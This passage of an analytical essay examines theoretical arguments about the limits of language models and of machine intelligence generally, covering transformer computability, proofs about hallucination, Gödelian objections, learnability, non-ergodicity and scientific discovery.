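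If a system left one unrepaired error in every million lines, it would have about a 1 in 24 million chance of writing 17 million correct lines. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude was that long, and Lean verified every step. An autoregressive model can therefore help produce very long work without an error when there is a reliable checker. LeCun's worry is still justified for most work, which has no such checker.

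### What a transformer can compute

A mathematical proof can show that a design has an inherent limit. In the 1980s and 1990s, most language models were trigram models, which predicted each word from only the two words before it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the sentence openings "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". A trigram model uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If both openings are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. Later networks could use the whole sentence, so they did not have this limit.

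Nearly all current language models are transformers, and researchers have proved limits for these too. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens at once. A longer input therefore adds parallel computation but no sequential steps.

A transformer that must answer at once can have trouble with tasks in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose that someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps the cups many times. The obvious way to find the ball is to follow the swaps in order. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) summarises earlier proofs that such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a size that grows only polynomially with the input. Most researchers believe that tracking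 the cups is not in this class. If they are right, no such transformer can give the correct answer for every number of swaps, even with ideal weights.

A chain of thought changes this because the network can read what it has already written. It can write down where the ball is after each swap and use that note for the next one. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from writing more steps:

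| Steps written for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more; probably still not whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| About n | Any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as the five cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in that kind of time |

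They prove the gains by showing that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, if it writes one token for each of the machine's steps. Their transformer is slightly idealised, and its numbers become more precise as the text gets longer. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result by Li and colleagues, who showed that written steps also let a transformer with fixed precision solve problems that must be worked through in sequence.

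The theorem about a single pass rules out an exact solution for inputs of every length, but it doesn't imply any particular error rate. A given network may be right on every sequence of swaps it is ever shown. The theorem also depends on unproved beliefs about which problems are hard, and in October 2026 AI refuted another such belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. People have a comparable limit. Few could find the ball at a glance from a written list of 50 swaps, but most could with a pencil.

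The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large transformer for as many steps as the hardest problems need would probably be impractical. Even so, the limits on what a language model can compute in a single pass don't prove that it can't reason.

### Must every machine make false statements?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove that every language model must give some wrong answers, whatever its design or training. They imagine a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer, and call any other answer a hallucination. Their proof has three steps:

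1. List all the models in some class, such as all those that answer within a reasonable time, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on. A model at a different stage of training counts as a different model.
2. List all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
3. Define the correct answer to s₀ as something other than h₀'s answer, the correct answer to s₁ as something other than h₁'s answer, and continue in the same way.

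Every model in the list is then wrong at least once. To make each model wrong infinitely often, Xu and colleagues define the correct answer to the nth question as one that differs from the answers of the first n models. The same method works for any single model that a computer could run.

This rules out a training method that could learn every possible set of correct answers from examples. But the correct answers in the proof are defined to contradict the models, so the proof gives no reason to expect a mistake about, say, the capital of France. By the same definition, a perfect pocket calculator hallucinates if the "correct" answer to every sum is one more than the calculator shows. One can also define, for any person, a set of "correct" answers that contradicts everything the person would say. Someone who thinks people escape limits on computation in some deeper way needs a separate argument,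 such as the one some philosophers base on Gödel's theorem.

The errors could also be extremely rare. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, note that an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. For example, infinitely many questions are longer than a million pages, but nobody asks them. They prove that suitable training can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as one likes, given enough good data and some knowledge of how long the questions will be. This may require more data than anyone could collect, so the theorem does not guarantee that hallucinations will disappear. But it shows that Xu and colleagues' proof does not explain why they occur. Xu and colleagues also accept that their general theorem does not apply to a model that gets information from outside sources, such as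 a database.

Kalai and colleagues offer a more practical explanation, which has two parts. The first concerns base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. A model that generated only true statements could also be used to judge whether a statement is true, by checking whether the model gives it a high enough probability. So a model that can't tell true statements from false ones will also generate false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that

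generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − v − δ,

where v is the number of acceptable answers divided by the number of false ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in its training text. Both are small for a typical base model that answers questions about birthdays, since each person has 364 wrong dates. If the model can only guess which dates are right, its judging error is one half and nearly all its answers will be false.

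Birthdays follow no pattern, so a language model can't work out a birthday that isn't in its training data. The share of facts that appear only once in that data is a good estimate of how much is missing from it, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. People would do no better if they had to name a date for everyone, but they can say they don't know.

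A model can do that too, so Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A database that answers "I don't know" to anything it doesn't contain never hallucinates. Later training can make a language model behave more like that database, though this increases δ.

The second part explains why hallucinations survive later training. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure therefore gains 0.3 points on average by guessing. Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

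"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, where t is the confidence the test demands. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing improves the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure. Students also bluff in exams that don't penalize wrong answers. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which benefits if people see hallucination as fixable, but their point about scoring is simple arithmetic.

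*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest claim. It argues that five weaknesses have theoretical roots that larger models can't remove: hallucination, poor use of long texts, faulty reasoning, unreliable use of retrieved documents, and difficulty combining text with images. Its first theorem uses the same method as Xu and colleagues. Its second theorem, that every model makes infinitely many errors, is true, but the paper's proof fails. On question k, the proof contradicts the model whose number is the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the proof contradicts each model only once.

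Their third theorem concerns the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program can solve it for every case. If a model that must always answer yes or no were wrong about only finitely many programs, someone could solve the problem by adding a table of the correct answers for those programs. Such a model must therefore be wrong about infinitely many. It could still be right about nearly every program that people ask about, and a model could avoid errors by answering "I don't know" when it can't determine the answer. No person has a general method for solving the halting problem either.

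Mohsin and colleagues also argue that a finite model can't store unlimited facts that follow no pattern. This is true, and it is a reason to let models look things up, but a finite brain has the same limit.

Many of the other problems that Mohsin and colleagues describe come from particular choices in training and design. For example, models use the later parts of long texts badly, partly because they see few long texts in training. The researchers suggest remedies, such as changing the order and length of the training texts. Such problems may show that making models larger is not enough, but they are not inherent limits if changes to the training or the network can overcome them.

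Theorems that apply to every computer can't support the view that language models are a worse route to human-level intelligence than other machines. If LeCun's JEPA systems run on computers, the proofs about unavoidable errors and the halting problem apply to them too.

### Is it still a language model?

One reader in the Astral Codex Ten discussion agreed that language models have intrinsic limits but added that "current AIs are no longer LLMs". Leading systems can run code, search the web and keep notes, and much of their skill in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning. LeCun and Browning's claim about systems trained on language alone may therefore not apply to them.

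The term "language model" can mean a network that has only learned to predict text and works without tools. Some limits of that design are well established, but few people now use such a system for serious work. The term can also include the leading systems, which add tools, memory and reinforcement learning. Evidence about the narrower design doesn't settle what these systems can do, so a critic who claims they have the same limits has to test them as a whole.

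Adding parts also makes it harder to argue that the design can't compute something. A transformer with unlimited external memory can in principle imitate any computer, so it could run whatever program a rival design would use. Anyone claiming an inherent limit then has to show that the system couldn't learn such a program from a realistic amount of data and computing power. The arguments about world models and continual learning are about what the system can learn, so they are more serious than arguments from the mathematics of a single pass.

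Defenders of language models should also be consistent about definitions. A model that succeeds only when it can write and run a program combines a neural network with explicit rules, roughly as Marcus recommended. Its success counts against the claim that such systems can't do the task, but it also supports Marcus's view that a network alone isn't enough.

### How long would a new paradigm take?

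In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander argues against people who conclude that human-level AI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm, or a basically different approach. He only needs to show that a replacement for language models could arrive soon, not that language models are enough.

He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. If a years have passed since the last breakthrough, one version of the rule puts the probability of another within t years at

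t / (a + t).

The transformer appeared nine years before Alexander wrote, so the probability of an equally important advance is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%, within three years and 50% within nine. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, and the probability of another advance of that size is about 25% within five years and 50% within 16. He expects the real wait to be shorter because there are now many more AI researchers and AI may soon help them.

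Alexander also thinks that a new approach would catch up quickly. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up their models, and they now have the computers to train large models. If language models stop improving, he expects companies to try alternatives that researchers have already proposed, and progress to continue from about the same point. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

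One weakness of this argument is that Lindy's law uses no information about the problem. It estimates when some advance as important as the transformer will arrive, but that advance might not supply what is missing. If it had a 50% chance of doing so, the 25% would fall to 12.5%.

A better reply is that a new paradigm might not be able to build on the progress of language models. Companies could reuse their computers, but perhaps not their data or their trained models. If Byrnes is right, a continual learner would have to train differently from the start. World models need video of ordinary activities, which is much harder to get than text, so startups are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. The head of one such company told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Silver's company has no product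 and probably won't have one for some time.

This reply makes a long delay more plausible, but it concerns only how long progress will take. Progress from GPT-2 to ChatGPT took about three years, and a company that already had the computers might repeat it faster once it had the data.

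## Arguments that no machine could match human intelligence

LeCun, Marcus and Chollet expect other kinds of machine to succeed where language models fail. Other critics argue that no machine will ever match human intelligence. The failures of existing machines can't establish that, so these critics argue from logic, the theory of computation, the mathematics of complex systems or the social nature of science. None of these arguments depends on current AI systems making mistakes.

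### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms together with exact rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements. He showed how to construct, for each such system, a statement G that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system could prove G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, which contradicts G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove G, which is exactly what G states, so G is true.

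The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this result shows that minds are not machines, and the mathematician Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Any machine that does mathematics is equivalent to some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, the machine can't prove its own statement G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
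4. The mathematician can therefore do something that the machine can't. The same holds for every other machine, so no machine is equivalent to a human mind.

Penrose concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate. His argument is about an ideal machine that never breaks its own rules, so it does not depend on the mistakes of real machines.

Turing answered an argument of this kind in 1950. He preferred to state it with one of his own theorems, because that theorem is directly about machines. Suppose a machine M answers yes-or-no questions, and a second machine, D, asks M whether D will ever answer "yes". If M replies "no", D answers "yes", and if M replies "yes", D never answers. M can avoid a mistake only by never replying. A person who knows that M will never reply can see that the correct answer is "no", because D will never answer either.

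Turing replied that every particular machine has questions it can't answer, but nobody has proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. He granted that people feel superior when they catch a machine out in this way, but argued that they shouldn't make much of it, because they often give wrong answers themselves and have beaten only one machine. Another machine could answer the question that the first one couldn't, although it would have an unanswerable question of its own, so nobody can beat all machines at once.

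Defenders of Lucas can reply that he only has to beat the particular machine that someone claims is equivalent to his mind. But this reply depends on the third step, which is the weakest. Gödel's theorem shows that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true, and a machine can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that the system is consistent. A system equivalent to a whole human mathematician would be far too complicated for anyone to check, and experts have been wrong about much simpler ones. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years on a system he hoped would be a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

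People also have blind spots of the same form. One example is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but nobody would conclude that they have a kind of intelligence that Lucas lacks.

AI has had some of its greatest successes in mathematics, where one might expect people to keep a clear advantage if mathematicians had an insight that no computer could imitate. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute Lucas, because it is a proof within a formal system, which is consistent with his argument. But it shows how little the supposed gap might matter, since a machine that can never settle its own statement G may still prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years.

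### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

A computer that matches human intelligence might be possible in principle, but nobody could build it if finding the right program took longer than the age of the universe. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved something close to this. They accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, so a suitable program may exist, but they argue that the search for it is hopeless in practice.

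They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect any number of examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation s with something that a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors or bias, and Ingenia may use any method of machine learning, including those that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, for which

Pr[A(s) is in Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

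Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ contains those that a person might show in situation s, and n is the length of the description of s. The fraction is the chance that a behaviour chosen at random would be human-like. If three out of 100 behaviours are human-like, the program's chance of choosing one of them has to exceed 3% by a margin ε(n). That margin can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n². Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as the chance of success is not negligible.

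This seems a very low bar, but van Rooij and colleagues argue that no method can clear it in a reasonable time, meaning a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. They start from an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone provides examples of questions with yes-or-no answers, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a small, fast program predicts every answer, or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to say which. The proof then has three steps:

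1. Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable. This follows from a theorem that Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved about learning programs from examples. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check.
2. Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could then run it several times on the examples in the puzzle and test the resulting programs on new examples. If the best one beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if not, none does.
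3. That would be a fast solution to an intractable puzzle, so Ingenia can't have such a method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". As supporting evidence, they cite the many errors that current systems make and people don't, which they say the theorem predicts. They expect rigorous tests to expose any system that seems human-like, and they tell anyone who thinks their own system is human-like that "you are not testing it critically enough". This makes their conclusion hard to refute, because they can attribute any apparent success to weak testing. In a later paper, van Rooij and Guest warn that "tasks are not capacities", so a system that does a task may lack the ability people would use for it. By the same reasoning, critics should be cautious about failures, since a system may have an ability and still fail a task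 that uses it.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a gap in the second step. Ingenia's method has to work only on examples of human behaviour, but the proof applies it to the puzzle, where the examples can follow almost any pattern. Human behaviour is far more structured. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. A method might therefore learn French well but learn nothing from strings of scrambled letters.

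Nothing in the proof's mathematics depends on human behaviour, so Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying the proof to labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection instead. It would then show that no machine can learn to classify the photographs, although neural networks have done so since 2012. It would also show that no machine can learn to tell dark images from bright ones, which only requires averaging the brightness of the pixels.

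The proof does establish that no fast method can learn every pattern a small program could produce, which computer scientists had long believed. Some patterns are designed to be unlearnable. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that examples of its output don't help predict the next one. Applying the result to human intelligence would require showing that human behaviour includes patterns like these and that intelligence depends on learning them.

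A defender might say that it does, because people can carry out any procedure, including a cipher. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, since their working memory is small. They would need pen and paper, and if the examples included what they wrote down, the procedure would be much easier to learn. If the examples left it out, the task might become impossible for reasons that have nothing to do with intelligence. No person could predict messages encrypted with a secret random key either.

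Learning also depends on inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, which produced the breakthrough on ImageNet, have a structure that suits natural images. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-level AI is possible, and accepts that nobody may ever find the right biases for it. But children learn to behave like people within a few years, so at least one kind of learner has suitable biases. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution supplied those biases and that engineers can't repeat its search, which may be true but doesn't follow from their theorem.

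Current systems also seem to meet the theorem's low standard, at least in some situations. A random string of letters would almost never be a sensible reply in conversation, but people often mistook GPT-4.5 for a human. Van Rooij and colleagues deny that existing systems meet the standard, and could argue that the difficulty appears only as situations become more complex. But the theorem doesn't specify how complex they must be, and that level might be far beyond anything a person faces.

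The October 2026 results in the theory of computation do not invalidate the proof, which assumes that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, even for methods that make random choices. OpenAI's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger claim about how quickly the work grows as problems get larger. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, by an internal Claude model. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that refuting the hypothesis would not establish that P equals NP, the claim that every problem with easily checked solutions also has a fast method for finding them.

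The refutation does weaken some of the claims made about the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues write that AI will be wrong in "exponentially many situations", but an NP-hardness proof doesn't by itself imply exponential growth. To get estimates of that kind, researchers usually assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis or a stronger version. Szeider points out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that if OpenAI's result holds, every such estimate rests on a false assumption.

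Szeider also calculated how large a problem must be before OpenAI's new method saves any work. The method tries every possibility on any problem with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a problem with that many. So a famous hypothesis about very large problems turned out to be false, but this made no difference to any problem that people can pose. A theorem about very large problems could be just as irrelevant to building an intelligent machine.

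### Complex systems and non-ergodicity

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that the obstacle is a lack of suitable mathematics:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Mathematics can model such systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
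3. Computers can only run mathematical models.
4. No computer can therefore reproduce the behaviour that human intelligence generates.

Faster computers would not help, because there is no model for them to run. Much of the case for the second premise depends on ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one example for a long time gives the same average as looking at many examples at once. For instance, rolling one die a million times gives an average of about 3.5, and so does rolling a million dice once each.

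Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a coin toss decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average growth across many players is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

or a gain of 5% per round. But a player who wins half the time will see each pair of rounds multiply their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical growth per round is therefore

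√0.9 ≈ 0.949,

which is a loss of about 5%. If many players start with £100 and play 100 rounds, their expected wealth is about £13,150, but the typical player has 52 pence left. Only about one in seven finishes ahead, and a few enormous winners account for the high average.

The connection with AI is that machine learning relies on averages over past examples. A developer adjusts a model f to reduce its average error on n training examples,

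(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)],

where each x is an input, y is the right answer and ℓ measures how wrong the model's answer is. A low average error is a good guide to future performance if future cases come from the same source as the training examples. If they don't, the model faces distribution shift, a difference between the situations it was trained on and those it later meets, and the low error guarantees nothing. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life always involves such shifts, so no set of examples can ever be an adequate sample of it.

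The gamble doesn't support that conclusion, because it involves no distribution shift. The odds are the same in every round, so a program that had watched a few thousand rounds could predict the next one as well as anyone. It could also work out that most players will lose. The difference between the two averages even disappears if one measures wealth by its logarithm, which changes by an average of

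½(ln 1.5 + ln 0.6) ≈ −0.053

per round, both over time and across players. Landgrebe and Smith warn that this simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. But if some non-ergodic processes are this easy to model, non-ergodicity alone can't be what makes the brain impossible to model.

Distribution shift is a problem, and many of the failures in earlier sections are examples of it. But a system with no guarantee of working in unfamiliar conditions may still work in them. Drivers who have only driven on the left have no guarantee of coping with driving on the right in France, yet most manage.

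Supporters of neural networks sometimes appeal to the universal approximation theorem, which shows that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes over a bounded range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith reply that training may never find suitable weights, even if they exist, and that the theorem assumes a fixed function, whereas the demands of real life keep changing. They are right that the theorem doesn't prove that machines can be intelligent, but this doesn't show that machine intelligence is impossible.

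A machine may not have to model human intelligence to match it. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess without a model of his brain. Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system, because drugs or illness that disturb only part of the brain can impair it. That is evidence about how the human brain works, but it doesn't show that a machine must work the same way. Similarly, a damaged wing can stop a bird from flying, yet aircraft fly without feathers or flapping.

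Engineers can build a system without fully understanding it. Turing wanted his definition of machines to include those whose builders couldn't satisfactorily describe how they worked because they had developed them largely by experiment. Neural networks fit that description well. In 2021 Landgrebe and Smith argued that AI models can't emulate dialogue because the speakers' intentions keep shifting. Language models now hold conversations well enough for people to mistake them for humans, although nobody wrote down a theory of conversation first. Longer and more demanding conversations might still expose them, which experiments can test.

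People face the same shifting world as machines. Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. Since people don't have a complete mathematical model of their surroundings, an intelligent system evidently doesn't need one. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that machines can't have whatever people use instead. They argue that machines can't have it because nobody can model it, but this assumes the disputed premise that a machine has to be a model of the brain.

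Human intelligence relies partly on continual learning, since people notice when their habits stop working and change them. A language model with fixed weights is at a disadvantage when the world keeps changing over months or years. This may be the strongest form of the argument that no machine could match human intelligence, but it applies to neural networks used with fixed weights, not to every machine.

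Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail tests that use constantly renewed, unpublished material, because they can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, that claim is false. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of Chandra and colleagues' unpublished physics problems, and no training data contained the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It is still unknown whether AI systems can stay reliable through years of change.

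Unlike many critics, they don't treat AI's failures as proof of inherent limits. They use OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench to cast doubt on AI's successes, but they describe their thesis as "modal and universal" and concede that flawed benchmarks can't show that it is true.

### Discovery and membership of a community

Harry Collins, a sociologist who has spent decades studying scientists, bases his argument on what scientific discovery requires. Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, begins with BACON, a program from the 1980s that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. One of these laws relates the time T that a planet takes to go round the Sun to its average distance a from it:

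T² / a³ is the same for every planet.

Mars, for example, takes 1.88 years to orbit the Sun and is 1.52 times as far from it as the Earth is. Both 1.88² and 1.52³ are about 3.5, so their ratio is about 1, as it is for the Earth. A program can easily find this pattern if someone gives it the right numbers. Kepler had to decide which observations to trust and what to look for in them, and then convince people who could have disagreed.

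Collins distinguishes closed problems from open ones. In a closed problem, people already agree on the data, the rules and what counts as an answer. Computers can solve such problems even when people can't, because they are faster and have more endurance. Collins counts chess, mathematics and even the prediction of protein shapes as closed problems. He calls the last of these "hypernormal" science because researchers no longer disagree about the basic entities involved. In open science, researchers still have to settle what the entities are and what counts as a result.

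He thinks people learn to do this by belonging to a group. No individual invented English or controls how it develops. A person who joins a group of specialists absorbs its knowledge by spending time among them. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) uses a 2014 study in which gravitational-wave physicists explained why they had ignored a fringe paper. A judgement like that may depend on knowing the people in a field and what they take seriously, much of which never appears in print.

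Observed failures play only a small role here. Collins considers the success of language models stunning and says they can nearly pass as members of a language-speaking group. He thinks the remaining difference is visible at the frontiers of science, "for those who know how to look".

AI's mathematical results of 2026 don't contradict this view, because Collins already allows that computers can solve mathematical problems that people can't. According to the introduction to his article, many mathematicians criticised OpenAI's announcement that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but his argument doesn't depend on that dispute. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, both in Lean, settled closed problems, which have a clear question and a definite answer. The physics problems that GPT-6 Astra solved were closed in the same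 sense.

A discovery that changed how scientists describe their subject would be a better test. In June 2025, RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* reported no example of a language model that had turned its training data into a new concept. It compared the models with August Kekulé, whose daydream of a snake eating its own tail led him to the ring structure of benzene. Since that paper, AI has found new proofs and algorithms, but none of the results described here is clearly a new concept like Kekulé's.

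AI's successes may be mostly in closed fields for another reason. Mukunda points out that mathematics, coding and weather forecasting provide plenty of data, quick feedback and clear right and wrong answers. Cancer research depends on living systems that may take years to respond, and more intelligence can't remove that wait. If he is right, human geniuses face the same obstacle, so slow progress in such fields would not show that machines lack a human ability. Giving AI systems a laboratory with fast experiments, in a field where researchers still disagree about what to measure, could separate the two explanations. Collins should expect the systems to fail, but if Mukunda is right, they might do well.

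The claim about new language also needs to be more exact. A language model can easily invent a word and define it. Collins seems to require that the word help a community deal with something unforeseen, and that the community adopt it. But then a machine's success would depend partly on whether scientists were willing to listen to it. Biologists largely ignored Gregor Mendel's work on heredity from 1866 until 1900, yet most people would still say that he made a discovery. However, Mendel had studied science in Vienna, so he wasn't entirely cut off from scientists.

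Even if discovery requires membership of a community, Collins's argument rules out every machine only if no machine can become a member. Language models learn from what a group has written, which is a poor substitute for working in it, but a future system might join a laboratory's meetings for years, remember the arguments and propose experiments. The article's introduction leaves this possibility open, since it claims that AI can "never" make a genuine discovery *without* involvement with practising scientists. Collins also answers "Not yet" when he asks whether people can build machines that mimic humans perfectly.

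In American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (2019), Peter Denning and Ted Lewis drew a much stronger conclusion from a similar idea: "human intelligence is not computable". They sorted machines into seven levels by their power to learn, from simple automation up to machines that think and understand, and found no working machines at the top two levels. They also argued that much of what people know is spread across their social networks. But calling a task uncomputable normally means that no program could ever do it, as Turing proved for the halting problem. Neither argument proves this about human intelligence, because the first describes only the machines that existed in 2019 and the second is a reason to include machines in social life.

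*LLMs can't jump* (2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, makes the narrower claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of abduction, the creative step in discovery where someone invents a cause to explain a surprising result. Einstein did this by imagining physical situations, which a system trained on text supposedly can't do. But The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy sees a possible solution in world models that let an agent intervene in a simulation, for instance by cutting a lift cable to see what happens. If that works, the limit applies to language models and not to all machines.

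### The argument from the brain

The most common reply to claims that no machine could match human intelligence is that human brains are physical systems that think, so at least some physical systems can think. This defeats any argument whose premises apply equally to brains. For example, the fact that none of a machine's simple parts understands anything doesn't show that the machine can't be intelligent, because no single nerve cell understands anything either.

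Some people reject the argument because they believe that thinking requires an immortal soul. Turing replied that this would limit God's power, since an almighty God could give a soul to an elephant with a suitable brain, or to a machine. Most of the critics in this section don't appeal to a soul. Penrose looks to physics for what machines lack, van Rooij and colleagues accept that thinking may be computation, and Landgrebe and Smith describe themselves as strict materialists.

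How much the argument proves depends on what counts as a machine. If any physical device counts, the brain is a thinking machine, so thinking machines are possible. But people usually mean something narrower. Turing excluded "men born in the usual manner", and thought that growing a person from a single cell would be a great feat of biology but wouldn't count as constructing a thinking machine. He restricted the question to digital computers, and the existence of brains doesn't show that a digital computer can think.

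A stronger version of the argument tries to fill this gap:

1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. It changes over time according to physical laws. In quantum mechanics, a closed system evolves according to U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ), where H is a mathematical description of the system's energy, t is time and ħ is a constant of nature.
3. A universal quantum computer can simulate any finite physical system as accurately as one likes. This is the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985.
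4. A computer could therefore simulate a brain, and the simulation would behave as the brain does.

Landgrebe and Smith raise three objections. The first is that the principle is a conjecture about physics, and they are right. Anyone who agrees with Penrose that the brain uses uncomputable physics will reject the principle, but they would then need to identify the uncomputable process and show that intelligence depends on it.

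Their second objection is that nobody could obtain the necessary information, since a brain contains roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will ever copy a particular brain particle by particle, but it matters less if the aim is to match human intelligence in general. A weather simulation can't reproduce the exact weather a year from now, but it can produce realistic weather. Turing gave a similar reply to the objection that nerves are not digital. He accepted that a digital machine would differ from a nervous system, but argued that the questioner in his test couldn't take advantage of the difference.

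Landgrebe and Smith also write that they don't claim a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once its equations and starting conditions are known. This large concession leaves open the possibility that a computer with the right program would match a human, and it limits their impossibility claim to what people can find out.

Their last objection is that even a perfect simulation of one brain would not predict an open, changing environment. The brain does not predict such an environment either. If the simulation received the same signals from its surroundings as the person and responded in the same way, it would cope with surprises equally well.

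Evolution also gives reason to doubt that people need a complete theory of the brain to build something as intelligent. Natural selection produced human brains without any theory, by keeping variations that worked. Developers train neural networks in a loosely similar way, adjusting the weights by trial and correction without specifying what each one should do.

Evolution also took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to human ones, through selection among vast numbers of animals. Engineers can borrow from the results and choose their own goals, so they may need much less time, but the existence of brains doesn't show how much less. It doesn't show that language models are the right design either, or that a digital computer could do the work of a brain at an affordable cost.
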